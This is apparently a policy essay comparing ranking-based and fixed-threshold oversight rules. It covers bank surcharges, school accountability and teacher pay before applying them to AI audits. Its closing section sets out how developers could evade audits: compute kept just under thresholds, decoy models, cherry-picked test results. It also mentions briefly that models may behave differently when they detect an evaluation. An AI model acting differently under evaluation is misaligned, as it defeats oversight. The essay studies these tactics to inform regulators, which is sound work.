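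The number of banks that score above the cutoff of 130 depends on how concentrated banking is. In a sample of 75 equal banks, each would score 133, so all 75 would be G-SIBs. If a few giants held nearly all the business, only those few would be. Leaving aside a cap on one category, the average score in a sample of 75 is always 133, so at least one bank must score above 130 and count as a G-SIB, however small and safe the world's banks become.

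The rule therefore combines features of relative and absolute standards. It can respond when one bank pulls away from the rest or when several large banks merge, which "audit the top fifth" can't do, but like any relative rule, it doesn't respond when all banks become more dangerous at the same pace.

### When growth looks like risk

Method 2 has the opposite fault. If prices double and a bank's business stays the same in real terms, its dollar exposures double, and so does most of its score. The Federal Reserve foresaw this in 2015 and promised to review the method periodically.

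In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed dividing the method 2 coefficients, the numbers that convert dollars into points, by 1.2. The figure comes from the gap between the two scores since 2019 (1.18 divided by 0.97 is about 1.2). After that, the coefficients would fall each year in line with the average growth of the American economy, including inflation, so a bank that grew at the same rate as the economy would keep the same score. If average growth over three years were negative, the Federal Reserve would leave the coefficients unchanged, because raising banks' capital requirements in a slump could make the slump worse.

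The case for removing inflation is strong because a change in prices does not make a bank more dangerous. The factor of 1.2 is harder to defend because it assumes that the relative score measures risk correctly and that the gap is the fixed scale's error. The relative score stayed level because banks elsewhere grew about as fast as the American ones, and it would have stayed level even if all of them had become more dangerous together. The Federal Reserve argues that systemic risk is "inherently a relative concept". That may be right, but arguably a bank should be compared with the economy its failure would damage, not with other banks. The proposed yearly adjustment makes that comparison, unlike the one-time cut.

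The choice of standard makes a large difference. The Federal Reserve estimated the effect of its proposal and three alternatives, all with the same changes to the indicators and to the weight of short-term funding.

| How the coefficients would change | Fall in combined method 2 scores | Fall in combined surcharges |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate from the latest global totals | 17% | 2.4% |
| Divide by 1.2 (the proposal) | 22% | 10% |
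| Adjust for inflation since 2015 | 30% | 18% |
| Cut by 40%, based on the growth in a reference bank's scores | 33% | 22% |

The proposal's 10 per cent reduction amounts to $23 billion of capital. Adjusting for inflation would reduce surcharges more than the proposal would at first, but less in the long run, because the economy has recently grown about two percentage points a year faster than consumer prices. If that gap persisted, the proposal's coefficients would be lower after about six years.

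The banks want a bigger cut than the Federal Reserve's. In a June letter, the trade groups BPI and Financial Services Forum (2026) call the 2015 rule methodologically flawed, partly because its coefficients don't account for more than a decade of economic growth. In *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, the Forum asks the Federal Reserve to adjust for all the growth since the end of 2012, which it puts at 91 per cent. This would lower bank A's exposure score in the earlier example from 600 to 314, compared with 500 under the Federal Reserve's one-time cut.

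The banks are less united about short-term funding. The Federal Reserve wants to score it as a dollar amount, which would help banks with relatively few risk-weighted assets and hurt those with many. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley support the change, while JPMorganChase and Bank of America have raised concerns (Volkova, 2026, *Clash of titans*).

Critics think the proposal is already too lenient. An article on Risk.net, *Surcharge of the light-touch brigade*, calculates that if the yearly adjustment had applied since 2015, the coefficients would have fallen by 39.4 per cent by 2025, lowering scores by more than twice as much as the Federal Reserve now proposes for the same indicators. Other opponents want surcharges to rise because they expect the failure of one of these banks to damage the economy more than it would have before. The Federal Reserve itself acknowledges that the proposal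 could make banks less resilient and require governments to step in more often or on a larger scale.

In testimony on 1 December 2026, the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman said she expected to finish the rule shortly but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). She also said that some of the Federal Reserve's other dollar thresholds had not been updated in four decades, and that it was working on a proposal to index them every five years. Meanwhile, the gap between the two scales keeps widening. Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, reports that six American banks face higher surcharges at home than under the Basel rules.

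As training methods improve, a fixed threshold in training compute comes to represent more risk, whereas inflation makes a fixed dollar threshold represent less.

### Shrinking for one day

Both methods take many of their figures from a single date, 31 December. A bank can therefore lower its score by cutting back the measured activities just before year-end and building them up again in January, a practice supervisors call window dressing.

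Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2022) found in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* that systemically important banks reduce a range of activities at year-end, which lowers their capital requirements. The reductions were larger at banks with more to gain and at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. The finding about banks with more to gain matters most, because ordinary seasonal changes in business would not obviously be larger at those banks. The Federal Reserve also cites a 2021 paper by Luis Garcia, Ulf Lewrick and Taja Sečnik as evidence of lower year-end figures. It cites an analysis by its own economists as well, which found that American G-SIBs cut their derivatives at year-end by more than other banks did.

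The average effect on scores looks small. The Federal Reserve estimates that replacing year-end figures with averages over the year would raise the relative scores of the eight American banks by 2 to 3 per cent and their method 2 scores by about 2 per cent, mostly because of derivatives. The estimate may understate the year-end dip, because a growing bank's average for the year would normally be below its December figure. But not all of the dip is deliberate. According to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*, the committee's research attributes around half of the year-end contractions it observed to window dressing. Three industry groups, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, told the committee that its proposed reform lacked robust evidence of such behaviour.

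Shrinking its score by 2 per cent can substantially lower the capital a bank needs if the bank is just above a surcharge threshold. Under the current method 2 rules, the surcharge rises by half a percentage point at 630 points. A bank that would normally score 635 could report 622 instead. If it has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, it would need $5 billion less capital. The lower surcharge would last at least two years, because decreases take effect a year earlier than increases. The Federal Reserve's proposal would replace the 100-point steps with 20-point ones, each changing the surcharge by a tenth of a percentage point, so the same reduction in score would lower required capital by about $1 billion.

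Banks can window-dress for the reporting date under either method, but the relative score changes who gains. Suppose bank A again has €3 trillion of the sample's €100 trillion, and some banks shrink by 10 per cent on the last day of the year.

| Who shrinks by 10% | Bank A's relative score | Bank A's fixed-scale score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 300 | 300 |
| Only bank A | 271 | 270 |
| Every bank except A | 332 | 300 |
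| Every bank | 300 | 270 |

On the fixed scale, every bank that shrinks gets a lower score. Under the relative method, no bank's score changes if they all shrink by the same proportion. Bank A still has a reason to shrink, because doing so lowers its score whatever the others do, and its score rises to 332 if it is the only one that doesn't. All the banks could therefore cut back every December for no benefit, while their customers find it harder to borrow or trade.

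In practice, some banks shrink more than others, so the relative score shifts part of the burden to those that shrink least. Naylor (2024) warns that window dressing by only a few banks can affect the capital requirements of all of them and lead supervisors to misidentify G-SIBs. Honest mistakes also affect other banks' scores. The Basel Committee notes that when one bank corrects its data, the score of every bank in the sample changes.

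The Federal Reserve proposes using daily averages for the activities that banks can most easily adjust, such as derivatives and securities held for trading, and monthly averages for some others. A bank that now lowers its score by shrinking around the reporting date would have to stay smaller for much of the year to get the same reduction, and would lose the business it gave up. But under the relative method, its score would still depend on what the other banks did.

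## What happened when American schools moved from a fixed target to the bottom 5%?

From 2002 to 2015, American federal law set public schools a fixed target of having every student proficient in reading and mathematics by 2014. In 2011, nearly half of the schools missed that year's target. The replacement law tells states to identify at least the lowest-performing 5 per cent of schools that receive federal poverty funds. The resulting list is short enough to act on, but the flagged schools improved in some places and not in others.

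### Every student proficient by 2014

The No Child Left Behind Act required states to "set absolute targets for school performance" (Gamoran, 2013, *Educational Inequality in the Wake of No Child Left Behind*). Each state used its own tests, chose the score at which a student counted as proficient, and set a target for the share of students who had to reach that score. It raised the target over time until it reached 100 per cent in 2014. A school that met its target had made "adequate yearly progress".

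A school could improve every year and still fail. Suppose 62 per cent of a school's students were proficient in 2009, when the target was 60 per cent, and that share then rose by 3 percentage points a year while the state raised the target by 8 points a year. The school would pass in 2009 and fail every year after that. By 2014, 77 per cent of its students would be proficient, 23 points below the target of 100 per cent.

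The law also applied the target separately to groups of students, such as those from poor families, so that a good average could not hide a group that was doing badly. This made failure more likely for schools with many groups. A school with five groups, each tested in two subjects, would have ten targets to meet. If it had a 95 per cent chance of meeting each one, and the results were independent, its chance of meeting all ten would be about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰).

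Title I schools, which received federal poverty funds, faced consequences if they failed two years in a row. *School Performance, Accountability and Waiver Reforms* (Dee and Dizon-Ross, 2017) explains that the schools' districts had to respond in specified ways, such as paying for tutoring, and that the measures became stricter with each further failure.

In March 2011 the education secretary, Arne Duncan, warned Congress that 82 per cent of schools might miss their goals within a year. He hoped the forecast would persuade Congress to rewrite the law, according to *AYP Glass Half Full for States* (McNeil, 2012). The Center on Education Policy estimated the real figure at 48 per cent, as McNeil (2011) reported in *Duncan’s 82% NCLB Failure Prediction Way Off Base, New Data Show*. But that estimate came out in December, three months after the government had begun inviting states to apply for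 waivers from the law.

The forecast was badly wrong about 2011, but the failure rate was still the highest since the law took effect, and the targets were due to rise for three more years. More than 43,000 schools had failed, according to eSchool News' *Half of schools fail to meet federal standards* (2011). No state education department could closely examine half of its schools, let alone turn them around. The lowest 5 per cent would have been about 4,500 schools if all of the country's roughly 90,000 public schools had received poverty funds.

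The failure rate ranged from 11 per cent in Wisconsin to 89 per cent in Florida. These rates are a poor guide to which state had better schools, because each state had its own tests, pass mark and timetable. In a 2007 report, *The Proficiency Illusion*, John Cronin and colleagues put the pass marks of 26 states on a common scale and found that they ranged from the 6th percentile of students to the 77th. A student at the 40th percentile could pass comfortably in one state and fail by a wide margin in another.

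### Students near the mark

A school's count of proficient students does not change when a student improves but stays below the proficiency mark, or when a student already above it improves further. Suppose the mark is 50 and a teacher has time to raise one student's score by 4 points. Helping a student who scores 48 adds one to the school's count, while helping a student who scores 30 or 80 adds nothing. Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues (2016), in *Pay by Design*, call this selective attention triage.

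*Left Behind by Design* (2010), by Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach, compares Chicago fifth-graders who took the Illinois state test in 2001, when little depended on the results, with those who took it in 2002, just after No Child Left Behind became law. It matches students who had done equally well in third grade. Students in the middle of the range scored higher in 2002 than similar students had the year before. Those in roughly the bottom fifth did no better, and the results for the strongest students were mixed.

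The comparison has no control group outside Chicago, so another change between the two years might explain the result. But a general improvement in teaching would probably have helped the weakest students too. Neal and Schanzenbach found a similar pattern after Chicago introduced its own accountability system in 1996, which used a different test. They concluded that the position of the mark affects how teachers divide their time among students of different abilities.

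While the target was 60 per cent, a school could pass without helping its weakest students. Raising it to 100 per cent should have removed the incentive to neglect anyone, since a school would fail if even one student fell short. But by the time the target was high enough to include the weakest students, many schools had no realistic chance of meeting it, and so had little reason to try.

### Lowering the mark

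States had a reason to make the mark easier to reach, because they set it themselves and their own schools faced the consequences of missing it. *Pay for Percentile* (Barlevy and Neal, 2011) cites evidence that several states inflated the growth in their proficiency rates. Its sources include *The Proficiency Illusion* and *Aiming for Efficiency Rather than Proficiency* (Neal, 2010).

Barlevy and Neal describe two ways a state could raise its proficiency rate without students learning more. It could write an easier exam and keep the scoring the same, or it could introduce a new exam and set a proficiency mark that was easier to reach than the old one. Suppose the old mark was 60, and a 60 on the old exam was as hard to get as a 70 on the new one. If the state set the new mark at 65, students who scored from 65 to 69 would count as proficient, although they would have missed the old mark.

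Outsiders have trouble proving that a state has lowered its mark for proficiency. To compare two exams, testing experts need students who have taken both or questions that appear in both, and the comparison involves technical choices that few people can check. Proficiency rates can also rise because students have learned more, and evidence about several states does not show that most states lowered their marks.

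Teachers can also raise scores without raising ability by preparing students for a particular test. Barlevy and Neal cite a 2002 review by Brian Stecher, which describes two districts where teachers stopped assigning compositions and had students look for mistakes in prepared passages instead. Some teachers in Arizona set mathematics problems only in the format of the Iowa Test of Basic Skills.

Fixed targets still did some good. A 2011 National Research Council review, summarised by Dee and Dizon-Ross, concluded that test-based incentives tend to raise achievement modestly, especially in fourth-grade mathematics. Earlier state schemes that published schools' results without labels or sanctions appeared to have no effect. The threat of consequences therefore probably mattered, even though schools and states found ways to weaken it.

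### From waivers to the lowest 5 per cent

The waivers that began in 2011 released states from the 100 per cent target and from the prescribed responses to failure. Most states applied for and received one. In return, each had to adopt more demanding academic standards and identify two kinds of low-performing school.

"Priority" schools were the lowest performers and had to make up at least 5 per cent of a state's Title I schools. States had to reform them in ways that federal officials specified in some detail. "Focus" schools had to make up at least another 10 per cent. They either contributed to achievement gaps between groups of students or were high schools with graduation rates that had been below 60 per cent for several years. States had more freedom in how they helped Focus schools. The waivers brought no extra money for either kind.

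Congress kept much of this system in the Every Student Succeeds Act, which President Obama signed in December 2015. Each state must identify schools for "comprehensive support", including at least the lowest-performing 5 per cent of its Title I schools. It must also identify schools where particular groups of students consistently do badly.

Comprehensive support also goes to every public high school where a third or more of students don't graduate, which is an absolute test. Suppose a state has 1,000 Title I schools, and 30 of its high schools meet this test. If all 30 raised their graduation rates above two-thirds, the graduation list would be empty, but the bottom 5% list would still contain at least 50 schools, however well all the schools were doing. If instead a recession or an epidemic pushed 100 more high schools below the line, the graduation list would grow to 130, while the bottom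 5% list could stay at 50.

Under the 5 per cent rule, each state ranks only its own Title I schools, which receive poverty funds. A school just inside the bottom 5 per cent of a strong state might do better than hundreds of unflagged schools in other states. The rule also doesn't cover a very weak school that receives no poverty funds, unless it is a high school with a low graduation rate.

The Trump administration has begun to loosen these requirements. In July 2025 the education secretary, Linda McMahon, invited states to apply for new waivers, and by mid-June 2026 Iowa, Louisiana and Indiana had received them. Whiteboard Advisors' *Iowa Receives ESEA Flexibility* explains that Iowa's waiver, granted in January, did not change how the state identifies low-performing schools. Iowa had originally asked for more, including waivers the secretary had no authority to grant, according to an advocate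 quoted in Chalkbeat's *Education Department approves funding flexibility for Iowa* (2026). Chalkbeat also reported that Kansas wanted to pause federal accountability requirements.

Indiana's waiver, approved on 16 June, is the broadest so far, according to Stone and Sawchuk (2026). It lets the state give academic results less weight in a school's score. PBS's *Indiana becomes the latest state to receive flexibility from Trump* reports that it is the Trump administration's first waiver to change an accountability system. The U.S. Department of Education says the change is meant to prioritize preparing high school students for college and careers.

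If Indiana still flags the lowest 5 per cent, the new weights will change which schools are on the list but not how many. Suppose school X scores 30 for academic results and 80 for career preparation, while school Y scores 45 and 40. With 80 per cent of the weight on academic results, X totals 40 and Y totals 44, so X ranks lower. With equal weights, X totals 55 and Y totals 42.5, so Y ranks lower. Under a fixed pass mark of 45, both schools would have failed with the old weights, but only Y would fail with the new ones.

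Critics worry about who will lose help as a result. EdTrust's *Approval of Indiana Waiver Abandons Federal K-12 Education Law* objects that schools will be able to "erase" a lack of progress among students who are learning English. A relative rule does not prevent this, because it flags the same number of schools whatever the score leaves out. Kirsten Baesler, the assistant secretary responsible for schools, told Education Week (2026) that any waiver "has to improve academic achievement", but it is too early to tell whether Indiana's will.

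### Did flagged schools improve?

Flagged schools are already weaker than others, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. Economists instead use regression discontinuity, which compares schools just above and just below the cutoff. One of the Medicare studies did the same with hospitals. Studies of the waiver years in three states reached different results.

Dee and Dizon-Ross studied Focus schools in Louisiana, where the state combined the label with a public F grade. Louisiana gave each school a performance score from 0 to 200, based mainly on test results. In 2011, the first year of letter grades, the 115 schools that scored below 65 received an F. The state changed this cutoff in later years. Despite the Focus label, the state used a fixed threshold, not a ranking.

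Being flagged had no measurable effect on school performance in any of the following three years. After three years, the first group of Focus schools seemed to be doing slightly worse than other weak schools, though most of the differences were not statistically significant.

This was surprising because F grades had worked elsewhere. Most studies of Florida's grading system, which began in 1999, found that it improved weak schools, and a study of New York City found that a low grade raised reading and mathematics scores within a year. Dee and Dizon-Ross suggest that Louisiana carried out its reforms unevenly and that the state's aims differed from the federal government's. Louisiana also replaced its tests in 2014–15 and changed them again the following year. The new tests may have distracted schools from the reforms, but they would not bias the comparison because they affected schools on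 both sides of the line.

Michigan provides a more direct test of flagging schools by rank. *Differentiated Accountability and Education Production* (Hemelt and Jacob, 2016) studied the state's Priority schools, which were the lowest performers, and its Focus schools, which had the largest gaps between stronger and weaker students. Neither label had an appreciable effect on staffing, on which students attended the schools, or on achievement.

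The gap in mathematics narrowed slightly for a short time in Michigan's Focus schools, but only because the stronger students did worse. The weaker students made no progress. If a school's stronger students average 80 and its weaker students 40, a fall from 80 to 77 narrows the gap by 3 points without helping anyone. Neither a ranking nor a threshold can correct this flaw in a score based on a gap.

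Kentucky had much better results. Sade Bonilla and Thomas Dee found in *The Effects of School Reform Under NCLB Waivers* (2017) that the state's Focus school reforms raised the share of students who were proficient by 17 per cent in mathematics and 9 per cent in reading. These are relative increases, so a school with 30 per cent of its students proficient in mathematics would have reached about 35 per cent.

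Two features may explain Kentucky's success. The state gave its Focus schools unusually explicit guidance, built around a plan for the whole school. When it identified these schools, it also combined several low-scoring groups of students into one large group, which may have encouraged schools to make broad changes instead of concentrating on a few students. Bonilla and Dee could not test these explanations separately because every Focus school in the state had both features.

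Neither type of selection rule was consistently followed by improvement. Schools improved after states ranked them in Kentucky but not in Michigan, and after states gave them fixed grades in Florida but not in Louisiana. What states did for the schools after flagging them seems to matter more. An AI regulator should probably expect the same, because an audit that leads to no clear demands on the developer may achieve little, however the system was selected.

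Like that Medicare study, these comparisons miss any improvement that the threat of being flagged produces on both sides of the line. They also provide little evidence about the very worst schools, which are far from the line and may respond differently.

### Paying teachers by rank

Barlevy and Neal ask how an education authority could reward teachers for good results without encouraging them to teach to a predictable test. They propose a relative rule they call pay for percentile.

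The authority groups students who start the year at the same level in similar classrooms. At the end of the year they all take an exam, and each student receives a percentile within the group. A student who does better than 70 per cent of the group counts as 0.70. The authority adds up the percentiles of each teacher's students and pays the teacher a bonus in proportion to the total.

Each percentile amounts to a set of contests between teachers. Suppose two teachers each have a student with the same score last year, and the teacher whose student does better this year wins a bonus, B. Let R be the value to society of one more hour of good teaching for that student. Let h be the amount by which the hour raises the teacher's chance of winning when both teachers are working equally hard. The extra hour then earns the teacher hB on average. This equals the value of the hour when

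B = R / h

If the hour is worth $5 and raises the chance of winning by 2 percentage points, the bonus should be $5 / 0.02 = $250. When each teacher competes against many others, a teacher who beats 70 per cent of them earns 70 per cent of the bonus. A teacher with three students at 0.70, 0.40 and 0.55 has a total of 1.65 and earns 1.65 × $250 = $412.50.

Unlike a proficiency mark, this formula gives teachers a reason to help every student, because a student who overtakes others at a similar level adds the same amount to the bonus whether that level is low or high.

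### Why rankings allow new tests

A fixed mark means the same thing from year to year only if the authority can put different exams on a common scale. To do this, it usually has to reuse some questions, or at least keep the same format, which lets teachers use old exams to predict new ones.

Barlevy and Neal show when this makes coaching worthwhile. Suppose an hour of coaching produces θ times as much learning as an hour of proper teaching, where θ is less than 1. Coaching also adds μ to the score by making students familiar with the questions, without teaching them anything. Teachers who care about scores will coach if

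θ + μ > 1

If θ is 0.4 and μ is 0.8, their sum is 1.2 and schools gain more from coaching than from teaching. If the authority writes completely new questions in a new format, μ might fall to 0.3. The sum would then be 0.7, and schools would gain more from teaching.

A ranking lets the authority change the exam every year, because it needs only the order of the students on one exam. If this year's exam is much harder than last year's, every score falls but the order need not change. But a ranking does not itself prevent coaching. If the authority reused the same exam every year, teachers would coach for it just as they do under a fixed mark.

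Ranking also removes the reward for lowering standards. Under a fixed target, all teachers gain if they can persuade officials to set an easier exam or a lower mark. Pay for percentile fixes the total bonus money, so teachers as a group gain nothing from an easier exam. They could still gain by agreeing with each other to work less, but Barlevy and Neal expect this to be difficult when many teachers compete anonymously.

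Percentiles, like Medicare's hospital scores, do not show whether the whole group is improving. Barlevy and Neal therefore recommend a second set of tests that reuses questions, covers only a random sample of schools, and does not affect anyone's pay. Teachers would have no reason to coach for it. The tax authorities' random audits serve a similar purpose. An AI regulator could use changing tests to rank models for audit and a separate, stable set to track whether the field was becoming more dangerous.

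### What the scheme assumes

For the contests to be fair, students must be compared with others who started at the same level, and if classmates affect one another's learning, their classes must also be similar. In practice, the authority has to estimate what a student's percentile would have been in a perfectly matched group. Colorado, Indiana and Massachusetts were already calculating percentiles of this kind when Barlevy and Neal wrote, but the method works best with a very large number of students.

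Teachers must also be about equally able, or not know how they compare with their rivals. If they differ in ability and know it, they all work less hard than they should, because a strong teacher can win without much effort and a weak one has little to gain by trying. A larger bonus could partly offset this.

Luck also has to play a large enough part. If results depended almost entirely on effort, a little more work would greatly increase the chance of winning, so h would be large and the bonus small. A teacher might then earn more by giving up than by working at the intended level. Barlevy and Neal prove that with enough randomness, it is a stable outcome for all teachers to choose the best level of effort.

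The scheme does not stop outright cheating, such as changing students' answers. It also rewards only what an exam can measure, so a teacher who encouraged curiosity would earn nothing extra. Competition between teachers in the same school could discourage them from helping one another, so Barlevy and Neal suggest that ranking whole schools or year groups may be better.

### Percentiles against fixed thresholds

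Mbiti, Romero and Schipper (2023), in *Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs*, compared pay for percentile with fixed thresholds in a nationally representative set of 180 Tanzanian primary schools. They randomly assigned 60 schools to each scheme and 60 to a control group. The average bonus was about half a month's pay under both schemes.

In the threshold schools, teachers earned money for each student who mastered particular curriculum skills, from recognising numbers to multiplication. Mbiti and colleagues used several thresholds so that teachers could earn money for weak students as well as strong ones. The table shows how many standard deviations higher students scored than the control group after two years.

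| Test | Fixed thresholds | Pay for percentile | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test that determined bonuses | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.096 (p = 0.097) |
| Separate test with no bonuses | 0.095 | 0.041 | 0.053 (p = 0.27) |

The thresholds did at least as well as the ranking, though neither difference was significant at the usual 5 per cent level. On the test with no bonuses, only the thresholds produced a significant gain over the control group. The thresholds were also cheaper to run, because they needed one test a year and no records linking each student's results over time.

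The gains under both schemes were less than half as large on the test that didn't affect bonuses. Because the two tests had similar content, Mbiti and colleagues think students tried harder on the one that counted. This gives AI regulators a reason to be cautious about improvements on the tests that trigger an audit, even if nobody has cheated.

The thresholds also did not produce the neglect that the Chicago study found. Students at every starting level made similar gains under both schemes, probably because there were several thresholds instead of one. Teachers may also have found fixed goals easier to work towards. Teachers in the percentile schools understood their scheme but expected bonuses 18 per cent lower than teachers in the threshold schools did.

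The threshold scheme was partly relative. Mbiti and colleagues paid more for skills that fewer students mastered, so a teacher's reward for each success depended partly on results in other schools. This kept the total cost within a fixed budget, which a set payment per student would not have done. The trial was also too short to show what would happen after teachers had spent years under either scheme, when Barlevy and Neal's concerns about coaching would matter most.

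Pay for percentile did better in China. Loyalka and colleagues randomly assigned 216 rural primary schools to a control group or to one of three schemes for mathematics teachers. All three schemes ranked teachers against one another. One ranked them by their class's average result at the end of the year, another by its average improvement over the year, and the third used pay for percentile.

Only pay for percentile had a significant effect, raising scores by about 0.15 standard deviations. Students of all abilities gained, and their teachers covered more material, including more advanced topics. Doubling the possible reward from about one month's salary to two made no significant difference.

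The Chinese trial tested only relative schemes, so it does not contradict the Tanzanian result that fixed thresholds can work at least as well. Other trials of pay for percentile have had mixed results. Mbiti and colleagues report that it improved learning in Rwanda, but that in Uganda it helped only the top students in schools that had textbooks. They also cite a review of American schemes, which found that rankings outperformed other designs.

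The Chinese trial suggests that a ranking motivates people best when they compete against others who start from similar positions. Grouping AI developers this way can conflict with auditing the most dangerous systems. Ranking small developers only against each other would give each of them a reason to improve, but it would also direct audits to the riskiest small developer even if a dozen large ones were more dangerous.

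## How could AI developers game each kind of rule?

A developer that wants to avoid an audit can try to change its own score, the comparison group, or the line between audited and unaudited systems. Lowering its score can work under either kind of rule, but changing the comparison group works only under a relative rule. Moving the line matters most under an absolute rule, though developers could also try to move it under a relative rule by lobbying for audits of the top tenth instead of the top fifth.

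There is little direct evidence of gaming, because the first audits under the Illinois law are not due until 2028. The table separates what researchers and reporters have observed in similar settings from predictions based only on incentives.

| What developers change | Rule affected | Observed | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own score | Both | Spanish firms stay just below a revenue line, and banks shrink at year-end | Developers would keep their compute or test results low |
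| The comparison group | Relative | AI companies choose which versions of a model enter a public ranking | Developers would enter decoys, wait for rivals or agree on low scores |
| The line | Mostly absolute | AI companies lobby over compute thresholds | Companies choose their positions to avoid audits |

### Lowering one's own score

A developer whose system scores just above a fixed threshold can avoid an audit by lowering the score slightly, while one whose system scores far above it has little reason to try. Schools had a similar incentive to concentrate on pupils near the proficiency mark. In the example of systems A to J, system D scores 72 and needs to lose only a little over 2 points to escape a threshold of 70. Under "audit the top fifth", system B scores 84 and would have to fall below system C, which scores 77. B's developer may not know C's score.

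If B did fall below C, the regulator would audit C instead, so C's developer would have a reason to report any trickery it noticed. When D falls below a fixed threshold, the regulator doesn't audit another system in its place, so no rival has that reason to complain. In theory, competitors therefore help to police a ranking, though they may rarely have the evidence to do it.

A developer may not need any trickery to keep its score low when the score is training compute. When the EU AI Act was drafted, pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) took 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, and more of it reliably produced stronger models. Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that governments were still writing laws on this assumption while the main companies were turning to other methods.

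Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter explain how these methods weaken the link between compute and capability. One method is reasoning training, which teaches a pre-trained model to work through problems at length. OpenAI probably spent less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute on the reasoning training for o1. The o1 model scored 77 per cent on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-4o, and 95 per cent on hard mathematics problems, compared with 50 per cent. Some of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer before it answered. Outsiders can only guess that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o.

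A developer could use 9 × 10^25 operations to pre-train a model and another 0.9 × 10^25 for reasoning training. The total of 9.9 × 10^25 would be just under the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws. The model might still be much more capable than one that crossed the threshold through pre-training alone.

Distillation has a similar effect, because regulators typically count the compute used to train the smaller model but not the larger one it imitates. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute.

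Developers can also improve a model after training by giving it more computing time for each answer, or tools such as web search and a coding environment. None of this adds to the model's training compute, so a model can become more dangerous after a regulator has decided not to audit it.

Epoch AI doubts that updating the thresholds would solve the problem, because an operation of reasoning training can add far more capability than an operation of pre-training, and nobody understands well how the methods combine. It still considers compute useful for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, partly because auditors can check the figures after training and compare them across companies. Test scores measure capability more directly, but models may behave differently when they detect an evaluation.

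Recent figures from Anthropic suggest that the 10^26 threshold already misses strong models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays a statement by co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, says that this count includes reasoning training and other later stages. A commenter there points out that "most" means the largest Claude models may have used more. If even one did, Anthropic would still be a frontier developer under the state laws.

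This is not evidence of gaming. McCandlish credits better algorithms for much of the recent progress, and Anthropic volunteered the figures despite the disadvantage of revealing them to competitors. But a regulator that saw only the compute totals could not tell an efficient developer from one that had planned its training to stay below the threshold.

### Changing the comparison group

A developer might try to hide a risky system among harmless ones. Whether this works depends on how the harmless systems score. The table shows which systems a regulator would audit if B's developer added new entries to the original ten.

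| New entries | Two highest | Top fifth | Within 10 points of the leader | 70 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B | A, B | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| Ten harmless systems scoring below 50 | A, B | A, B, C, D | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| One harmless system, X, scoring 95 | X, A | X, A | X, A | X, A, B, C, D |

Low-scoring entries do not help B under any of these rules. A decoy, meaning a harmless system with a high score, takes B's place under all three relative rules. Decoys are possible only when the score is a poor measure of risk. If the score were training compute, the developer would have to spend as much on the decoy as on a leading model, which few would do to avoid an audit. If developers rated their own systems, a decoy would cost almost nothing.

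Low-scoring entries would also help a developer if a regulator ranked developers by the average risk of their systems. A developer with one system that scores 84 could add three that score 20 and bring its average down to 36. Ranking developers by their riskiest system would prevent this.

The best evidence that AI companies choose their entries strategically comes from Chatbot Arena, LMArena's public ranking of chatbots. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined about 2 million of its head-to-head comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and found that the organisers let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories tested none.

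A developer can inflate its ranking by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score. This works even if the versions are identical, because each score includes some luck. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

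The scores for the identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points either way. If those are 95 per cent margins, the standard deviation due to luck is about 11 points. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 22 points above its true level on average, and real differences between versions would add to this. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but their results are inconsistent. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Their live test is more convincing, although it covered only two pairs of models.

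Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared in fewer comparisons than its commercial rivals. They also acknowledge that some of the problems may have developed gradually, as the organisers made concessions to large companies.

Meta and the others wanted to rank high, whereas a developer facing an audit ranking would want to rank low. It could use the same selection in reverse by testing several versions and submitting the one that appeared least risky. This would also work against a fixed threshold. If a system's true score is 72 and its test results are normally distributed around that score with a standard deviation of 3 points, a single result has a 25 per cent chance of falling below 70, and the lowest of five independent results has a 77 per cent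 chance.

Singh and colleagues recommend that the organisers publish every result and limit each company to a few private versions at a time, for example three. A regulator could similarly require developers to hand over all their results. Commercial pressure might also help, because a developer that deliberately did badly on a capability test would look weak to customers who saw the score.

The organisers of a ranking can affect it by choosing which systems stay in. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models on Chatbot Arena had almost stopped appearing in comparisons without notice to their developers, while the official list of retired models had only 47. Since a model's rating depends on its opponents, these removals can make the ratings less reliable. Developers facing an audit ranking would have a similar interest in which models it included, for instance whether it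 covered foreign models or ones that anyone can download.

Rivals could also agree to keep all their scores low. Participants in the tax experiments colluded less than theory allows, but most were strangers who could not talk to each other. There is no comparable evidence about AI developers.

### Moving the line

Lobbying over thresholds is legal and mostly public, so it is easier to document than the other two kinds of manipulation. It is harder to interpret, because a company may sincerely believe its preferred threshold is the right one.

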